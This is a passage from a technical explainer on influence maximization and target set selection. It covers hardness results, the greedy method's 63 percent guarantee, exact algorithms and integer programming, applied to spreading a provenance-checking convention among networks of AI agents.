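The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n, but that is enough to refute ETH. For a million variables, log log n/√log n is about 0.97 with logarithms to base 2, so the exponent would be only 3 percent smaller than n even if the hidden constant were 1.

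Most hardness results for seeding do not rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). *Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than 2^n* (2018) uses it, as the treewidth bounds do, to rule out exact algorithms that run in time 2^o(n + m) on networks with n agents and m links, even when all thresholds are two and no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours. Charikar and colleagues used a stronger assumption related to ETH to show that, for k of at least three, no algorithm can find k seeds in time O(n^(k − ε)) on networks with one-way links. Trying every set of k agents would then be close to the best possible method.

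| What the result excludes | Assumption | After the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| An efficient exact algorithm | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| An efficient algorithm with Chen's factor | P ≠ NP | Unaffected |
| A factor that depends only on k, in time f(k) × n^c | FPT ≠ W[P] | Unaffected |
| A constant factor when thresholds are high only on average | Unique games conjecture | Unaffected |
| A factor of n^(1/2 − ε) | Planted dense subgraph conjecture | Unaffected |
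| Finding k seeds in time O(n^(k − ε)) | Strong form of ETH | Holds under a version that is still open |
| An exact algorithm in time 2^o(n + m) | ETH | A slightly weaker bound holds under another hypothesis |
| An exact algorithm in time f(w) × n^o(√w) | ETH | Holds under a hypothesis about cliques |

The bound for k seeds still holds because its proof uses conditions of any length, while the new algorithms handle only conditions of a fixed length, such as three variables. Brunner and colleagues confirm that the version for conditions of unlimited length is still open.

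For the 2^o(n + m) bound, they offer a replacement assumption, the 1990 Satisfiability Hypothesis of Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can decide in time O(2^(L^(1 − ε))), for any fixed ε > 0, whether all the conditions in a list of total length L can hold together. The new algorithms don't come close to reducing the exponent from L to L^(1 − ε). The 2018 proof converts 3SAT into a seeding problem of proportional size, so if the hypothesis holds, the method of Brunner and colleagues still rules out an exact algorithm that runs in time 2^O((n + m)^(1 − ε)). A revision of *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016), posted the day after OpenAI's announcement, makes a similar repair to a result about finding dense groups.

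The treewidth bound is harder to repair. Its proof converts the search for a k-member clique into a seeding problem whose treewidth w is at most proportional to k². A seeding algorithm with exponent o(√w) would therefore find cliques in time f(k) × n^o(k), which ETH had ruled out. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is not known to rule out such a clique algorithm. The old argument turns it into a 3SAT algorithm whose exponent is smaller than the number of variables by a factor that may grow extremely slowly, and the hypothesis rules out only larger savings.

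Molter describes a substitute assumption that Stefan Szeider proposed. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one node from each row of a k × k grid of nodes. Trying every choice takes time k^k, and Szeider hypothesizes that no algorithm solves the problem in time 2^o(k log k). This implies that no algorithm finds cliques in time f(k) × n^o(k), so it also restores the bound of Ben-Zwi and colleagues. However, the hypothesis is new as an assumption, and researchers used to derive the same claim from ETH.

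Even with ETH refuted, there is good reason to expect the exponent of n to grow with treewidth, though it is less certain how fast it must grow. Bazgan and colleagues report that the seeding problem is W[1]-hard when treewidth is the parameter. An algorithm that runs in time f(w) × n^c, with c the same for every treewidth w, would therefore imply FPT = W[1], where W[1] is a class that contains FPT and lies within W[P]. The refutation of ETH does not settle whether FPT = W[1].

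### What this means for one deployment

These theorems don't imply that a particular deployment is hard to seed, because they rule out only algorithms that succeed on every network. They also describe what happens as networks grow, so a computer may still be able to solve a case with 60 agents exactly.

Many of the hard networks are also very artificial. In Chen's construction, an input of size N = 10 requires 100,000 intermediate agents for a single link between the first two layers. No operator would build such a network by accident. The networks with hidden groups are more worrying because they look random. But if the agents in a dense group share an operator, the seeder may be able to identify the group from account records instead of from the links.

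The hardness results limit what a seeder can conclude from a computed answer. If a program returns 400 seeds, the smallest target set might have 390 members or 12. Unless P = NP, no efficient program can reliably narrow that range on every network, so a vendor who promises near-optimal seeds for any population is promising too much.

The seeder can still look for a lower bound on the number of seeds a particular network needs. Every blocking group must contain at least one seed, so a network with 35 blocking groups that share no members needs at least 35 seeds. If a program has found a target set of 40, the seeder then knows that this set is at most five seeds larger than the smallest one.

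## Spending a fixed number of seeds: when the greedy method works

A seeder who can persuade only five operators has little use for a target set of 40 and needs to know which five would spread the convention furthest. This is the fixed-budget problem of Kempe and colleagues, which is to choose the k seeds that produce the largest expected number of adopters, called the spread.

The greedy method chooses one seed at a time. For each agent, it estimates how much the expected spread would grow if that agent became a seed. It adds the agent with the largest gain and repeats this until the budget runs out, never removing a seed it has chosen. Kempe and colleagues proved that when thresholds are random, this method achieves at least about 63 percent of the best possible spread.

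### Thresholds drawn at random

In this version of the model, the seeder doesn't know the thresholds, because each agent draws one uniformly between 0 and 1 after the seeder has chosen. The weights of the arrows into each agent sum to at most 1. The probability that an agent has adopted therefore equals the total weight of its neighbours that have adopted. For example, if that weight is 0.5, the agent has adopted with probability 0.5, since that is the probability that its threshold is at or below 0.5.

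The proof replaces this process with one that is easier to analyse. Before the cascade starts, each agent v keeps at most one of its incoming arrows. It keeps the arrow from u with probability w(u,v), and keeps none with the remaining probability. The seeds then convert every agent they can reach along the kept arrows.

The two processes produce the same final sets of adopters with the same probabilities. Suppose that neighbours of v with a total weight of 0.5 have adopted but v has not, and that another neighbour with weight 0.25 now adopts. In the threshold process, v's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, so the new adopter converts v with probability 0.25/0.5 = 1/2. In the arrow process, v cannot have kept an arrow from the earlier adopters, or it would have adopted already. Given this, the probability that it kept the arrow from the new adopter is 0.25/(1 − 0.5),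 which is also 1/2. The same calculation works for every agent in every round.

### Why seeds have diminishing returns

Once every agent has kept or discarded its arrows, each seed reaches a fixed group of agents, and the total spread is the number of agents in at least one of these groups. A new seed adds only the agents that no earlier seed reaches, so choosing more seeds beforehand can reduce the number it adds but never increase it. A function with this property is called submodular. The expected spread is an average over all the ways agents might keep or discard their arrows, and an average of submodular functions is also submodular.

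In small networks, we can calculate the spread by hand if we follow the kept arrows backwards, as *Limitations of Greed* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) explains. We start at any agent, move to the neighbour whose arrow that agent kept, and repeat until we reach a seed or return to an agent we have already visited. The probability of reaching a seed is the probability that the starting agent adopts. For the six agents from two firms, with a weight of 1/3 on every arrow, this gives the middle column of the table. The last column gives the number of adopters when every agent needs exactly two adopting neighbours.

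| Seeds | Expected adopters, random thresholds | Adopters, threshold of two |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3.25 | 1 |
| A1 and A2 | 4.44 | 3 |
| A1 and B1 | 4.62 | 2 |
| A1 and B2 | 5.16 | 6 |

With random thresholds, the first seed adds 3.25 adopters on average and the best second seed adds 1.91. With a threshold of two, the first seed adds only itself, but the best second seed adds five adopters.

### The 63 percent guarantee

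Let M be the spread of the best possible k seeds, and suppose the greedy method has reached a spread of s. Adding the k best seeds to the current set would bring the spread to at least M, so together they would add at least M − s. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them separately also sum to at least M − s. So at least one of them would add (M − s)/k or more, and the agent the greedy method picks next adds at least as much.

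Each choice therefore closes at least a fraction 1/k of the remaining gap. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of M, so the greedy method achieves at least a share

1 − (1 − 1/k)^k

of the best spread. This is 75 percent for two seeds and 65 percent for ten. As k grows it falls towards 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent. If the seeder estimates the spread by simulation, the guarantee is lower by an amount that more simulation can make as small as desired.

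Schoenebeck and colleagues show that the greedy method's guarantee cannot be improved in the linear threshold model when observation can be one-way, as it mostly is on Moltbook. If all observation is mutual, the guarantee is slightly better, but the improvement shrinks towards zero as the number of seeds grows.

The greedy method also did well when Kempe and colleagues simulated cascades among 10,748 physicists, linked by joint papers, with up to 30 seeds. The greedy seeds reached about 18 percent more people than the physicists with the most links did, and over 40 percent more than those with the shortest average distance to everyone else. Many of the best-connected physicists were clustered together, so seeding all of them was wasteful. The network was too large to compute the best possible spread, so the simulations do not show how close the greedy method came to it.

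The guarantee still holds if the seeder chooses operators instead of agents. An operator's agents together reach every agent that any one of them reaches, so the argument about overlapping groups applies to operators too.

### When thresholds are fixed and known

If thresholds are fixed and the seeder knows them, the guarantee no longer holds. Kempe and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a spread within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of the best, where n is the number of agents and ε is any positive number. Any choice of seeds comes within a factor of n, because at least one agent adopts the convention and at most n can. The theorem therefore rules out almost any useful guarantee.

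The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some k of a given set of lists together include every item. Each list and each item becomes an agent, and an item agent adopts once any list that contains it has adopted. Kempe and colleagues then add a very large group of agents that adopt only when every item agent has. If some k lists include every item, seeding them converts the whole group. Otherwise, with any k seeds, the only members of the group that adopt are those seeded directly. An algorithm that came reasonably close to the best spread would therefore reveal which case holds, which is NP-hard to determine.

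Knowing the thresholds makes the problem harder because it raises the standard of comparison. The seeder is no worse off, since they can ignore the information. But the best seeds for one particular set of thresholds may depend on a rare combination of agents, and an algorithm has to find that combination to come close to the best possible spread. When thresholds are random, nobody can plan around such combinations, so the best possible spread is easier to approach.

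### From one agent's response to the whole network

Kempe and colleagues suspected that the greedy guarantee depends only on how individual agents respond, and Mossel and Roch proved this in *Submodularity of Influence in Social Networks* (2009). Their result assumes that each agent's probability of having adopted depends on which of its neighbours have adopted, and that more adopting neighbours never lower it. It also assumes that an additional neighbour raises this probability by no more when it joins a larger group of adopters than when it joins a smaller group contained in the larger one. Under these conditions, the expected spread through the whole network is also submodular, so the greedy guarantee applies.

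Their proof compares four cascades, which start from seed set A, seed set B, their intersection and their union. Diminishing returns means that the expected numbers of adopters from A and B add up to at least as much as those from the intersection and the union. Mossel and Roch add the seeds in stages, which does not affect which agents end up adopting, and leave the seeds that are only in B until last. At that point, the threshold of an agent that has not adopted is equally likely to lie anywhere in the rest of its range. Mossel and Roch can therefore reverse that part of the range, so that high thresholds become low ones, without changing any probabilities.

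After the reversal, an agent adopts once its response has risen by a certain amount since the last stage began. Because the response has diminishing returns, it rises at least as much in the cascade from B, where fewer agents had already adopted, as in the cascade from the combined set. So every agent that adopts in the combined cascade also adopts in the cascade from A or from B. Any agent that adopts in the cascade from the shared seeds also adopts in the cascades from both A and B, which completes the comparison.

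The theorem also allows other measures of success. For example, a seeder could count the operators with at least one adopting agent instead of counting agents, because this measure also has diminishing returns.

### Why S-shaped responses fall outside the theorem

For agents that respond to the number of their adopting neighbours, the relevant response is F(m,k), the probability that an agent has adopted by the time m of its k neighbours have. The theorem requires that the increases in F never grow from one neighbour to the next. In terms of the measured adoption curve f, this means that

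f(m + 1,k) ≤ f(m,k)/(1 − f(m,k)).

So f may rise slightly. If an agent adopts with probability 0.2 when one neighbour has adopted, its probability when two have adopted may be as high as 0.25. The invented agent from the discussion of adoption curves had a probability of 0.5 at two neighbours, and its F rose by 0.20, then 0.40, then 0.16. The theorem does not cover this agent, because the second neighbour added twice as much to F as the first.

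S-shaped curves, which several experiments found in language models, have the same problem at their lower end. A fixed threshold of two is the extreme case, because the first neighbour has no effect and the second makes the agent adopt. In Baumann and Starnini's experiment, however, the model shared the gun-rights post with probability 0.82 when one of its three contacts had shared it, so the other two could add at most 0.18 in total. The greedy method may therefore be safe for a convention that agents readily adopt from a single neighbour.

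Mossel and Roch also show that their condition is necessary. If an agent's response violates it, we can build a network where that agent observes a group of agents that observe nobody. The expected spread is then the number of seeds in the group plus the probability that the observer adopts, so the spread has increasing returns wherever the observer's response does.

A small violation of diminishing returns is enough to make the problem hard. In *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2017) study responses in which the second adopting neighbour adds more than the first and later neighbours add less and less. They cite evidence that people respond this way when they join communities, buy recommended products and pass on messages on Twitter. For any fixed response of this kind, they prove that coming within a factor of N^τ of the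 best spread is NP-hard, where N is the number of agents and τ is a positive constant that depends on the response. So unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best spread.

These results concern the worst possible networks, and the greedy method may still do well on others. *Effective submodularity of influence maximization on temporal networks* (2022) examines a model of disease on networks whose links change over time. Spread in this model is not submodular, but the greedy method was still effective in practice. This is only mildly reassuring for someone seeding a convention, because a single contact can transmit a disease, while an agent with a threshold of two never adopts after contact with only one adopter.

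### How the greedy method can waste its budget

Suppose 100 agents each need two adopting neighbours before they adopt the convention. Twenty of them form a strip, in which each agent observes the two nearest agents on each side. The other 80 form 40 pairs, in which each agent observes only its partner and so never adopts unless it is a seed.

The first seed converts no other agent, whichever one the seeder chooses. But two adjacent seeds anywhere in the strip convert all of it. If agents 7 and 8 are seeds, agents 6 and 9 each observe both of them and adopt in the first round. Agents 5 and 10 adopt in the second, and so on to both ends.

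With two seeds, each of the 100 agents would add one adopter as the greedy method's first choice. If the method breaks this tie at random, it has an 80 percent chance of picking an agent outside the strip. Each remaining agent would then still add only one adopter, so the method ends with two adopters instead of 20. More seeds help, because once the method has picked one agent in the strip, its next choice converts the rest. With ten seeds, the probability that it fails to convert the strip falls to 12 percent.

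The failure becomes certain if we change the paired agents' threshold to one. Seeding one of them then also converts its partner, for a gain of two, while a first seed in the strip still has a gain of one. The greedy method therefore puts all ten seeds on pairs and converts 20 agents. Putting two seeds in the strip and eight on pairs would convert 36. If the strip had 1,000 agents, the best choice would convert 1,016, and the greedy method would still convert 20.

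Angell and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Don't Be Greedy*, give a similar example with agents that respond at random. A single adopting neighbour converts an agent with probability 1/n², and two convert it for certain. The network consists of two stars, each with a centre linked to n² other agents, and a group of n agents that all observe one another. Seeding the centre of a star converts one other agent on average, slightly more than seeding a member of the group does. The greedy method therefore seeds both centres and ends with about four adopters, although with two seeds in the group, all n of its members would have adopted.

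### Choosing seeds in groups

The seeder can instead evaluate pairs of seeds. A network of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs, which is manageable, but about 166 million groups of three. When every threshold is two, the seeder can discard most pairs in advance, since two seeds convert nobody unless some agent observes both. In the original network of 100 agents, only 70 of the 4,950 pairs have a common observer, and each of those 70 converts the whole strip. If agents need three adopting neighbours, no pair converts anyone, and the seeder has to evaluate larger groups.

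Angell and Schoenebeck use the network's communities to avoid checking every possible seed set. Their method splits the network in two and keeps splitting each part until every part is a single agent. It then works back up, storing the best seed set it finds for each part and each number of seeds up to k. To find these sets, it tries every way of dividing the seeds between the part's two halves. This lets it put ten seeds into one community even if the first adds almost nothing. It evaluates a number of seed sets proportional to nk², compared with nk for the greedy method.

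They tested this with 20 seeds on two real networks and two artificial ones. In one test, each person's chance of adopting followed an S-shaped curve and reached one half when two-thirds of their friends had adopted. On a Facebook network of 1,034 people, the greedy method produced 24 adopters, including the seeds, while the community method produced 88. On a network of scientific co-authors, the greedy method produced 51 and the community method 79. The gap was smaller on one of the artificial networks, where the community method produced 102 adopters and the greedy method 96. The community method also did slightly better when returns diminished, by 6 to 8 percent on average. It did much worse when the researchers split the network at random, so it depends on finding real communities.

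*Think Globally, Act Locally* (Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu, 2020) studies a theoretical model of random networks made of communities within larger communities, where agents in the same small community are much more likely to be linked. Every agent adopts once r of its neighbours have adopted, where r is the same for all agents and at least two. Unless links between communities are extremely rare, the best plan is to put every seed in the community that scores highest on a measure of density that also takes size into account. This is because, when a seed fails to convert a community, the next seed placed there has a better chance of converting it than the failed one had.

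This result gives a seeder a simple plan that requires knowing the communities but not the individual links. It assumes very large communities, a small, fixed number of seeds, and a threshold defined as a count of adopters. If well-connected agents need more adopters than others, as in Baumann and Starnini's measurements, a dense community may be harder to convert than the theory suggests.

### Lowering thresholds instead of converting agents

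A seeder can also make agents easier to convert. An operator that won't let its agent follow the origin-record convention unconditionally might still agree to an instruction such as "start refusing instructions without records once one of the agents you work with does". This lowers the agent's threshold to one.

Such an instruction may also reduce the operator's losses. With the payoffs used earlier, a seed with five neighbours loses 10 until others join, whereas an agent that waits for one neighbour to adopt first loses only 5.

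*How to Influence People with Partial Incentives* (Demaine, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2014) lets the seeder divide a budget among agents in any proportions. An agent adopts once its incentive plus the influence of its adopting neighbours reaches its threshold. Suppose nine agents, each with a threshold of 0.2, form a chain in which each observes the one before it with a weight of 0.1. The budget is 1, the price of converting one agent outright. A single seed converts nobody else, because its influence of 0.1 is below the next agent's threshold. But if the seeder spends the same budget by giving 0.2 to the first agent and 0.1 to each of the other eight, the first agent adopts at once and the others follow in order.

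Demaine and colleagues prove that the greedy guarantee of about 63 percent still holds when thresholds are random and responses have diminishing returns. When thresholds are fixed, coming within a factor of n^(1 − ε) of the best spread is still NP-hard.

Cordasco, Gargano and colleagues (2016), in *Whom to befriend to influence people*, consider incentives that each lower one agent's threshold by one neighbour, and look for the smallest number that converts everyone. Chen's hardness result carries over to this problem, but they solve it efficiently on trees, rings and networks where everyone observes everyone. For any network, if the seeder may give an agent as many incentives as its threshold requires, they also show how to convert everyone with at most

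Σ t(v)(t(v) + 1)/(2(d(v) + 1))

incentives, where t(v) is agent v's threshold and d(v) is its degree. The six agents have thresholds of two and degrees of three, so the sum is 4.5 and four incentives are enough. For example, the seeder can use two to convert A1 outright and one each on A2 and B1. A2 and B1 then adopt because they observe A1, and the other three follow. Converting A1 and B2 as seeds also takes four incentives, but it requires both firms to run an agent that follows the convention unconditionally. With partial incentives, only one firm has to do so.

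Partial incentives can also restore diminishing returns. Suppose an instruction has the same effect on the invented agent as one adopting neighbour. The agent then adopts with probability 0.20 before any neighbour has, and its neighbours add 0.40, 0.16 and 0 as they adopt in turn. Each adds no more than the one before, so if every agent responds this way, the Mossel–Roch theorem applies and the greedy method regains its guarantee.

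Experiments are needed to tell whether real instructions work like this. Banerjee and Moghaddas measured roughly additive effects, which supports the assumption that an incentive adds to the influence of neighbours. But their "credulous" persona also made agents accept implausible claims, so an instruction should lower the threshold for one named convention without making the agent less sceptical in general.

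### The cost of estimating the spread

All these methods require knowing how far each candidate seed set would spread the convention. This is hard to calculate exactly, even in the linear threshold model with random thresholds. Kempe and colleagues therefore simulated the cascade 10,000 times for each seed set and averaged the results, which was about as accurate as 300,000 runs. Choosing 30 seeds from 10,748 physicists means evaluating about 322,000 seed sets, or 3.2 billion simulated cascades. This takes a lot of computing time, even with no queries to the models.

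Kempe and colleagues describe two ways to save time. One, CELF, uses the fact that an agent's gain can only shrink as the seed set grows. In each round, it skips any agent whose gain in an earlier round was smaller than the best gain found so far in that round. The other, by Christian Borgs and colleagues, picks a random agent many times and works backwards each time to find all the agents that could have reached it along kept arrows. The greedy method then chooses seeds that appear in as many of these groups as possible. The running time is almost proportional to the size of the network.

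Neither shortcut is safe when agents have S-shaped responses. In the strip, the gain from seeding agent 8 jumps from 1 to 19 once agent 7 is a seed, but CELF might never recheck that gain. The backward method fails because an agent that needs two adopting neighbours can't be reached along a single arrow.

Increasing returns also make the estimates less reliable, because cascades tend to either stop early or convert almost everyone. Suppose a seed set converts 10,000 agents in 1 percent of simulations and almost nobody in the rest. Its expected spread is about 100 agents, but 100 simulations have a 37 percent chance of producing no large cascade. The seeder should run many more simulations for the most promising sets, and look at both the average spread of each set and how often it produces a large cascade.

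## Computing a seed set: easy networks, exact solvers and heuristics

Chen's theorem rules out an efficient method that comes close to the smallest target set on every network, but a seeder has only one network to solve. It makes sense to shrink that network first, then calculate limits on the size of its smallest target set, and then check whether the network's shape or size lets a computer find that set exactly. If not, a heuristic (a method without a useful guarantee) can still find a seed set, and the limits show how much smaller that set might be. Here the thresholds are known counts, the goal is full adoption, and observation is mutual unless stated otherwise.

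### Shrinking the network

An agent whose threshold exceeds its number of neighbours never adopts through the cascade, so it must be a seed.

*A Hybrid Matheuristic for the Spread of Influence on Social Networks*, by Pereira, de Rezende and Yunes, adds a rule for agents that adopt only after all their neighbours have. Such an agent can't influence its neighbours unless it is a seed. If seeding all its neighbours costs no more than seeding the agent, the seeder can seed them instead, and so can delete the agent from the network. When all seeds cost the same, this rule applies to agents with one neighbour and a threshold of one.

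The seeder then runs the cascade from the forced seeds, deletes every agent that adopts, and lowers each remaining agent's threshold by the number of its neighbours that adopted. Deletions can force further seeds, so the seeder repeats the rules until nothing changes. If the network splits into separate pieces, the seeder can solve each piece on its own.

### Limits on the number of seeds

We can get an upper limit on the number of seeds needed by putting the agents in a random order and seeding every agent v that has fewer than t(v) neighbours ahead of it. These seeds always form a target set because each agent v in turn is either a seed or has at least t(v) neighbours ahead of it that have already adopted, so it adopts too.

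Agent v and its d(v) neighbours form a group of d(v) + 1, and v is equally likely to take any place within that group. It becomes a seed if it takes one of the first t(v) places, which has probability t(v)/(d(v) + 1). The expected number of seeds is therefore

Σ t(v)/(d(v) + 1),

where any term above 1 counts as 1. At least one order does no worse than the average, so a target set of this size or smaller exists.

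Counting links gives a lower limit on the size of the seed set. In a successful cascade, every unseeded agent v has at least t(v) neighbours that adopted before it. If each v is assigned its links to those neighbours, no link is assigned twice, because only one of its ends can adopt after the other. The thresholds of the unseeded agents therefore add up to at most the number of links.

Suppose 100 agents have ten neighbours each and a threshold of six. The upper limit is 100 × 6/11, or about 54.5, so some set of 54 seeds is enough. The network has 100 × 10/2 = 500 links. With s seeds, 6(100 − s) can be at most 500, so the seeder needs at least 17 seeds. Both limits hold however the links are arranged. The earlier bound for strict majorities gives a lower limit of only 10.

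Counting links gives no useful lower bound when thresholds are low. If 100 agents all observe one another and each needs 2/5 of the other 99 to adopt first, the threshold is 40. The thresholds add up to 4,000, which is less than the 4,950 links, so the count doesn't rule out having no seeds at all. But the first non-seed agent to adopt must have 40 seeds among its neighbours, so at least 40 are necessary. The upper limit is also 40 (100 × 40/100), so the smallest seed set has exactly 40 agents.

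### A hierarchy solved by hand

Suppose a coordinator has three managers, each with three workers, and every agent observes those directly above and below it. At a threshold of 2/5, a worker adopts the convention once its one neighbour has, a manager once two of its four neighbours have, and the coordinator once two of its three have.

This network is a tree, and Chen showed that the problem is easy to solve on trees. The method works from the bottom up and seeds an agent only if it could not adopt even after the agent above it had. Delaying a seed in this way is safe because seeding an agent helps the rest of the tree at least as much as seeding one below it.

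1. Each worker adopts once its manager has, so no worker needs to be a seed.
2. No worker adopts before its manager, so the coordinator could supply only one of the two adopters that a manager needs. All three managers become seeds.
3. The coordinator observes three adopters and needs two, so it adopts.

The answer is three seeds. The thresholds add up to 17 and there are 12 links, so the seeds' own thresholds must add up to at least 5. None exceeds 2, so two seeds are too few. The random-order limit is 6.2 for the full network. If the seeder first deletes the nine workers, the limit falls to 3.5, which also gives three seeds.

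Small changes to the hierarchy alter the answer considerably.

| Change | A smallest seed set | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | The three managers | 3 |
| One manager's threshold falls to one | The other two managers | 2 |
| The coordinator reads nobody | The coordinator and the three managers | 4 |
| Neither coordinator nor managers read those below them | The coordinator | 1 |
| Only workers can be seeds | Two workers in each of two teams, one in the third | 5 |

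If the coordinator hands out tasks but never reads what comes back, it must be a seed. That gives every manager one adopting neighbour, but each manager needs two, so the seeder must also seed someone in each team. If the managers ignore their workers too, each manager observes only the coordinator. Two-fifths of one neighbour rounds up to one, so seeding the coordinator alone converts everyone.

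Observation in this last network runs one way, without loops. Raghavan and Zhang (2019), in *A Branch-and-Cut Approach for the Weighted Target Set Selection Problem*, point out that the problem is trivial on such networks. The smallest target set is exactly the agents whose thresholds exceed the number of agents they observe. Every other agent adopts once the agents it observes have adopted. So in a large network where observation is mostly one-way, only the loops make the problem difficult.

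The bottom-up rule assumes that all agents are equally hard to seed. If managers are much harder to persuade than workers, persuading five workers may take less effort than persuading three managers. Raghavan and Zhang (2021), in *Weighted target set selection on trees and cycles*, give a method for trees that accounts for these differences, and its running time is still proportional to the size of the tree.

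### Other networks with fast exact methods

When every agent observes all the others, the seeder can sort the agents by threshold and seed those with the highest. With s seeds, the agent with the j-th lowest threshold, t(j), adopts if s + (j − 1) is at least t(j), where j − 1 counts the agents before it. The number of seeds required is therefore the largest value of t(j) − (j − 1), as long as no threshold exceeds the number of other agents. In Granovetter's second crowd, this value is 2 − 1 = 1 for the second-lowest threshold and 0 for all the others, so one seed is enough.

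Chiang and colleagues extend this to networks made of rings and fully connected teams that meet at single shared agents. Their method starts with a team connected to the rest of the network through one shared agent. It finds the smallest seed set that would convert the team's other members once the shared agent adopts. If several sets are equally small, it picks the one that leads the most neighbours of the shared agent to adopt before the shared agent does. It then lowers the shared agent's threshold by that number, deletes the rest of the team and repeats the process on the next team.

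They also solve chordal networks in which no threshold exceeds two. A network is chordal if every ring of four or more agents has a link between two members that are not next to each other in the ring. If a chordal network stays connected after the removal of any single agent, and every threshold is two, any two linked agents form a target set. This is why two adjacent seeds anywhere in the earlier 20-agent strip convert all of it. If even one agent has a lower threshold, one seed is enough.

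The six-agent network from two firms isn't chordal, because two agents of one firm and their counterparts in the other form a ring of four without a shortcut. But it belongs to another family that Chiang and colleagues solved, in which each agent has r attributes, such as firm and role, and observes the agents that differ from it in exactly one. With a threshold of two, the smallest target set has 1 + r/2 members, rounded up. Two attributes therefore require two seeds, whether there are two firms with three agents each or 50 firms with 80 agents each. This depends on the threshold staying at two, whereas a threshold of 2/5 of an agent's neighbours would rise with the number of neighbours.

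For networks of small treewidth, the algorithm of Ben-Zwi and colleagues works through the bags of a tree decomposition. For each bag, it records which members are seeds, the order in which the others adopt, and how many more adopters each one needs from outside the part already processed. Without the order, the algorithm could accept a solution in which two parts of the network each adopt only after the other. An agent may still need nearly as many adopters as there are agents in the network, so the exponent of n in the running time grows with the treewidth. If no threshold exceeds a constant, there are far fewer cases to record, and *Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than 2^n* lists a version of the algorithm whose exponent does not grow with the treewidth.

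Another way to avoid this growth is to limit how often links cross. A network is outer k-planar if we can draw its agents on a circle, with straight lines for links, so that each link crosses at most k others. Trees and rings have k = 0. The six agents, placed in the order A1, A2, A3, B3, B2, B1, have k = 2, because the link between A2 and B2 crosses two others. *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (Ren and Bodlaender, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds the smallest target set of such a network in time n⁵ × k^O(k), whatever the thresholds.

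Their algorithm cuts the circle along lines that each cross at most k links. At most k + 2 agents on one side of a cut can then affect adoption on the other. All but the two agents at the ends of the cut have at most k neighbours across it, so each can need at most k adopters from the other side. Only the two end agents can need more, so the exponent of n stays fixed.

The algorithm needs the drawing as input, and finding one can be hard. Networks with large hubs are also unlikely to qualify. For example, if two hubs share the same n neighbours, the treewidth is only 2, but every such drawing has a link whose number of crossings grows in proportion to n.

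### Integer programming

A general-purpose solver can handle many networks without a convenient shape. The seeder writes the problem as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers. In Pereira and colleagues' version, s(v) is 1 if agent v is a seed and 0 otherwise, and f(u,v) is 1 if u's adoption counts towards v's threshold. The solver minimises the number of seeds, Σ s(v), or their total cost if some agents cost more to seed than others, under four conditions.

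| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s(v) + f(u,v) ≤ 1 | A seed needs no influence |
| f(u,v) + f(v,u) ≤ 1 | Influence runs one way along a link |
| Σ f(u,v) + t(v)s(v) ≥ t(v), summed over v's neighbours u | Each agent is a seed or reaches its threshold |
| Σ f around any loop of L ≥ 3 agents ≤ L − 1 | Influence never runs all the way round a loop |

Without the last condition, three agents in a ring with thresholds of one could each rely on the agent before it, and the program would return no seeds.

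The solver uses a method called branch and cut. It first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower limit on the number of seeds. It then splits the problem into cases, such as f(u,v) = 0 and f(u,v) = 1, and drops any case whose limit is no better than the best seed set found so far. A network can have an enormous number of loops, so the solver adds a loop condition only when a candidate solution violates it.

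For the 100 agents with ten neighbours and a threshold of six, setting every s to 1/6 and every f to 1/2 satisfies all four conditions. The s values add up to 16.7, which gives the same lower limit of 17 as counting links. The two limits match because adding up the third condition over all agents and applying the second reproduces the counting argument. To raise the limit, the solver has to split cases.

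The choice of variables greatly affects how many cases an exact solver can rule out. An older formulation has one variable for each agent in each round. Raghavan and Zhang tested it on n agents that all observe one another and have thresholds of n − 1, where n − 1 seeds are necessary. When the variables can take fractional values, its lower bound on the number of seeds is at most n/2^(n − 1). For ten agents the bound is at most about 0.02, although nine seeds are necessary, so the solver can rarely rule out a case.

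With a stronger formulation, Raghavan and Zhang ran branch and cut on 180 problems built from 18 real networks, the largest with about 155,000 members. They drew each member's threshold at random between one and its degree, and its weight as a seed between 1 and 100. Their solver found a target set with provably the lowest total weight for 60 of the problems, and its solutions were on average within 0.9 percent of the best possible. Pereira and colleagues later solved 174 problems from a public collection of 260, which includes these 180, by giving exact solvers good starting solutions. Of those 174, 61 had not been solved before.

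This is far better than worst-case theory suggests. But none of the real networks in the collection consists of AI agents; they include networks of file-sharing hosts, internet routers and Facebook users. The random thresholds also average about half an agent's neighbours, however many it has, whereas Baumann and Starnini's model needed a much smaller share of its contacts when it had many. The benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to how hard agent networks are to solve.

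A seeder who wants to minimise the number of operators involved, instead of the number of agents seeded, can add a variable z for each operator, require z ≥ s(v) for each of its agents v, and minimise the sum of the z's. An operator with seeded agents then counts once, however many there are.

If everyone must adopt in the first round, the problem is easier in practice. Raghavan and Zhang (2022), in *Rapid Influence Maximization on Social Networks*, solved 51 of 100 such problems exactly on networks of up to about 2.5 million members, and came within 0.2 percent of the optimum on average. A solution to this problem is also a target set, but it may be much larger than necessary.

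### Exact search with a worst-case guarantee

Integer programming can still take exponential time on a difficult network. *Solving Target Set Selection with Bounded Thresholds Faster than 2^n* gives exact algorithms with a better running-time guarantee than checking all 2^n seed sets. Ignoring factors that grow much more slowly, the number of steps grows as 1.90345^n when no threshold exceeds two and as 1.98577^n when none exceeds three.

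The saving comes from skipping cases. Suppose an agent v has a threshold of two and two neighbours whose status is still undecided. There are eight ways to choose seeds among these three agents. Four of them use two or more seeds, and the search can replace all four with the one that seeds only the two neighbours, because they then convert v. This leaves five cases.

The gain is modest in practice, since for 60 agents 1.90345^60 is only about 20 times smaller than 2^60. When the paper appeared in 2018, nobody knew whether any algorithm for arbitrary thresholds could improve on 2^n to c^n, for some constant c below 2.

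### A heuristic that removes agents one by one
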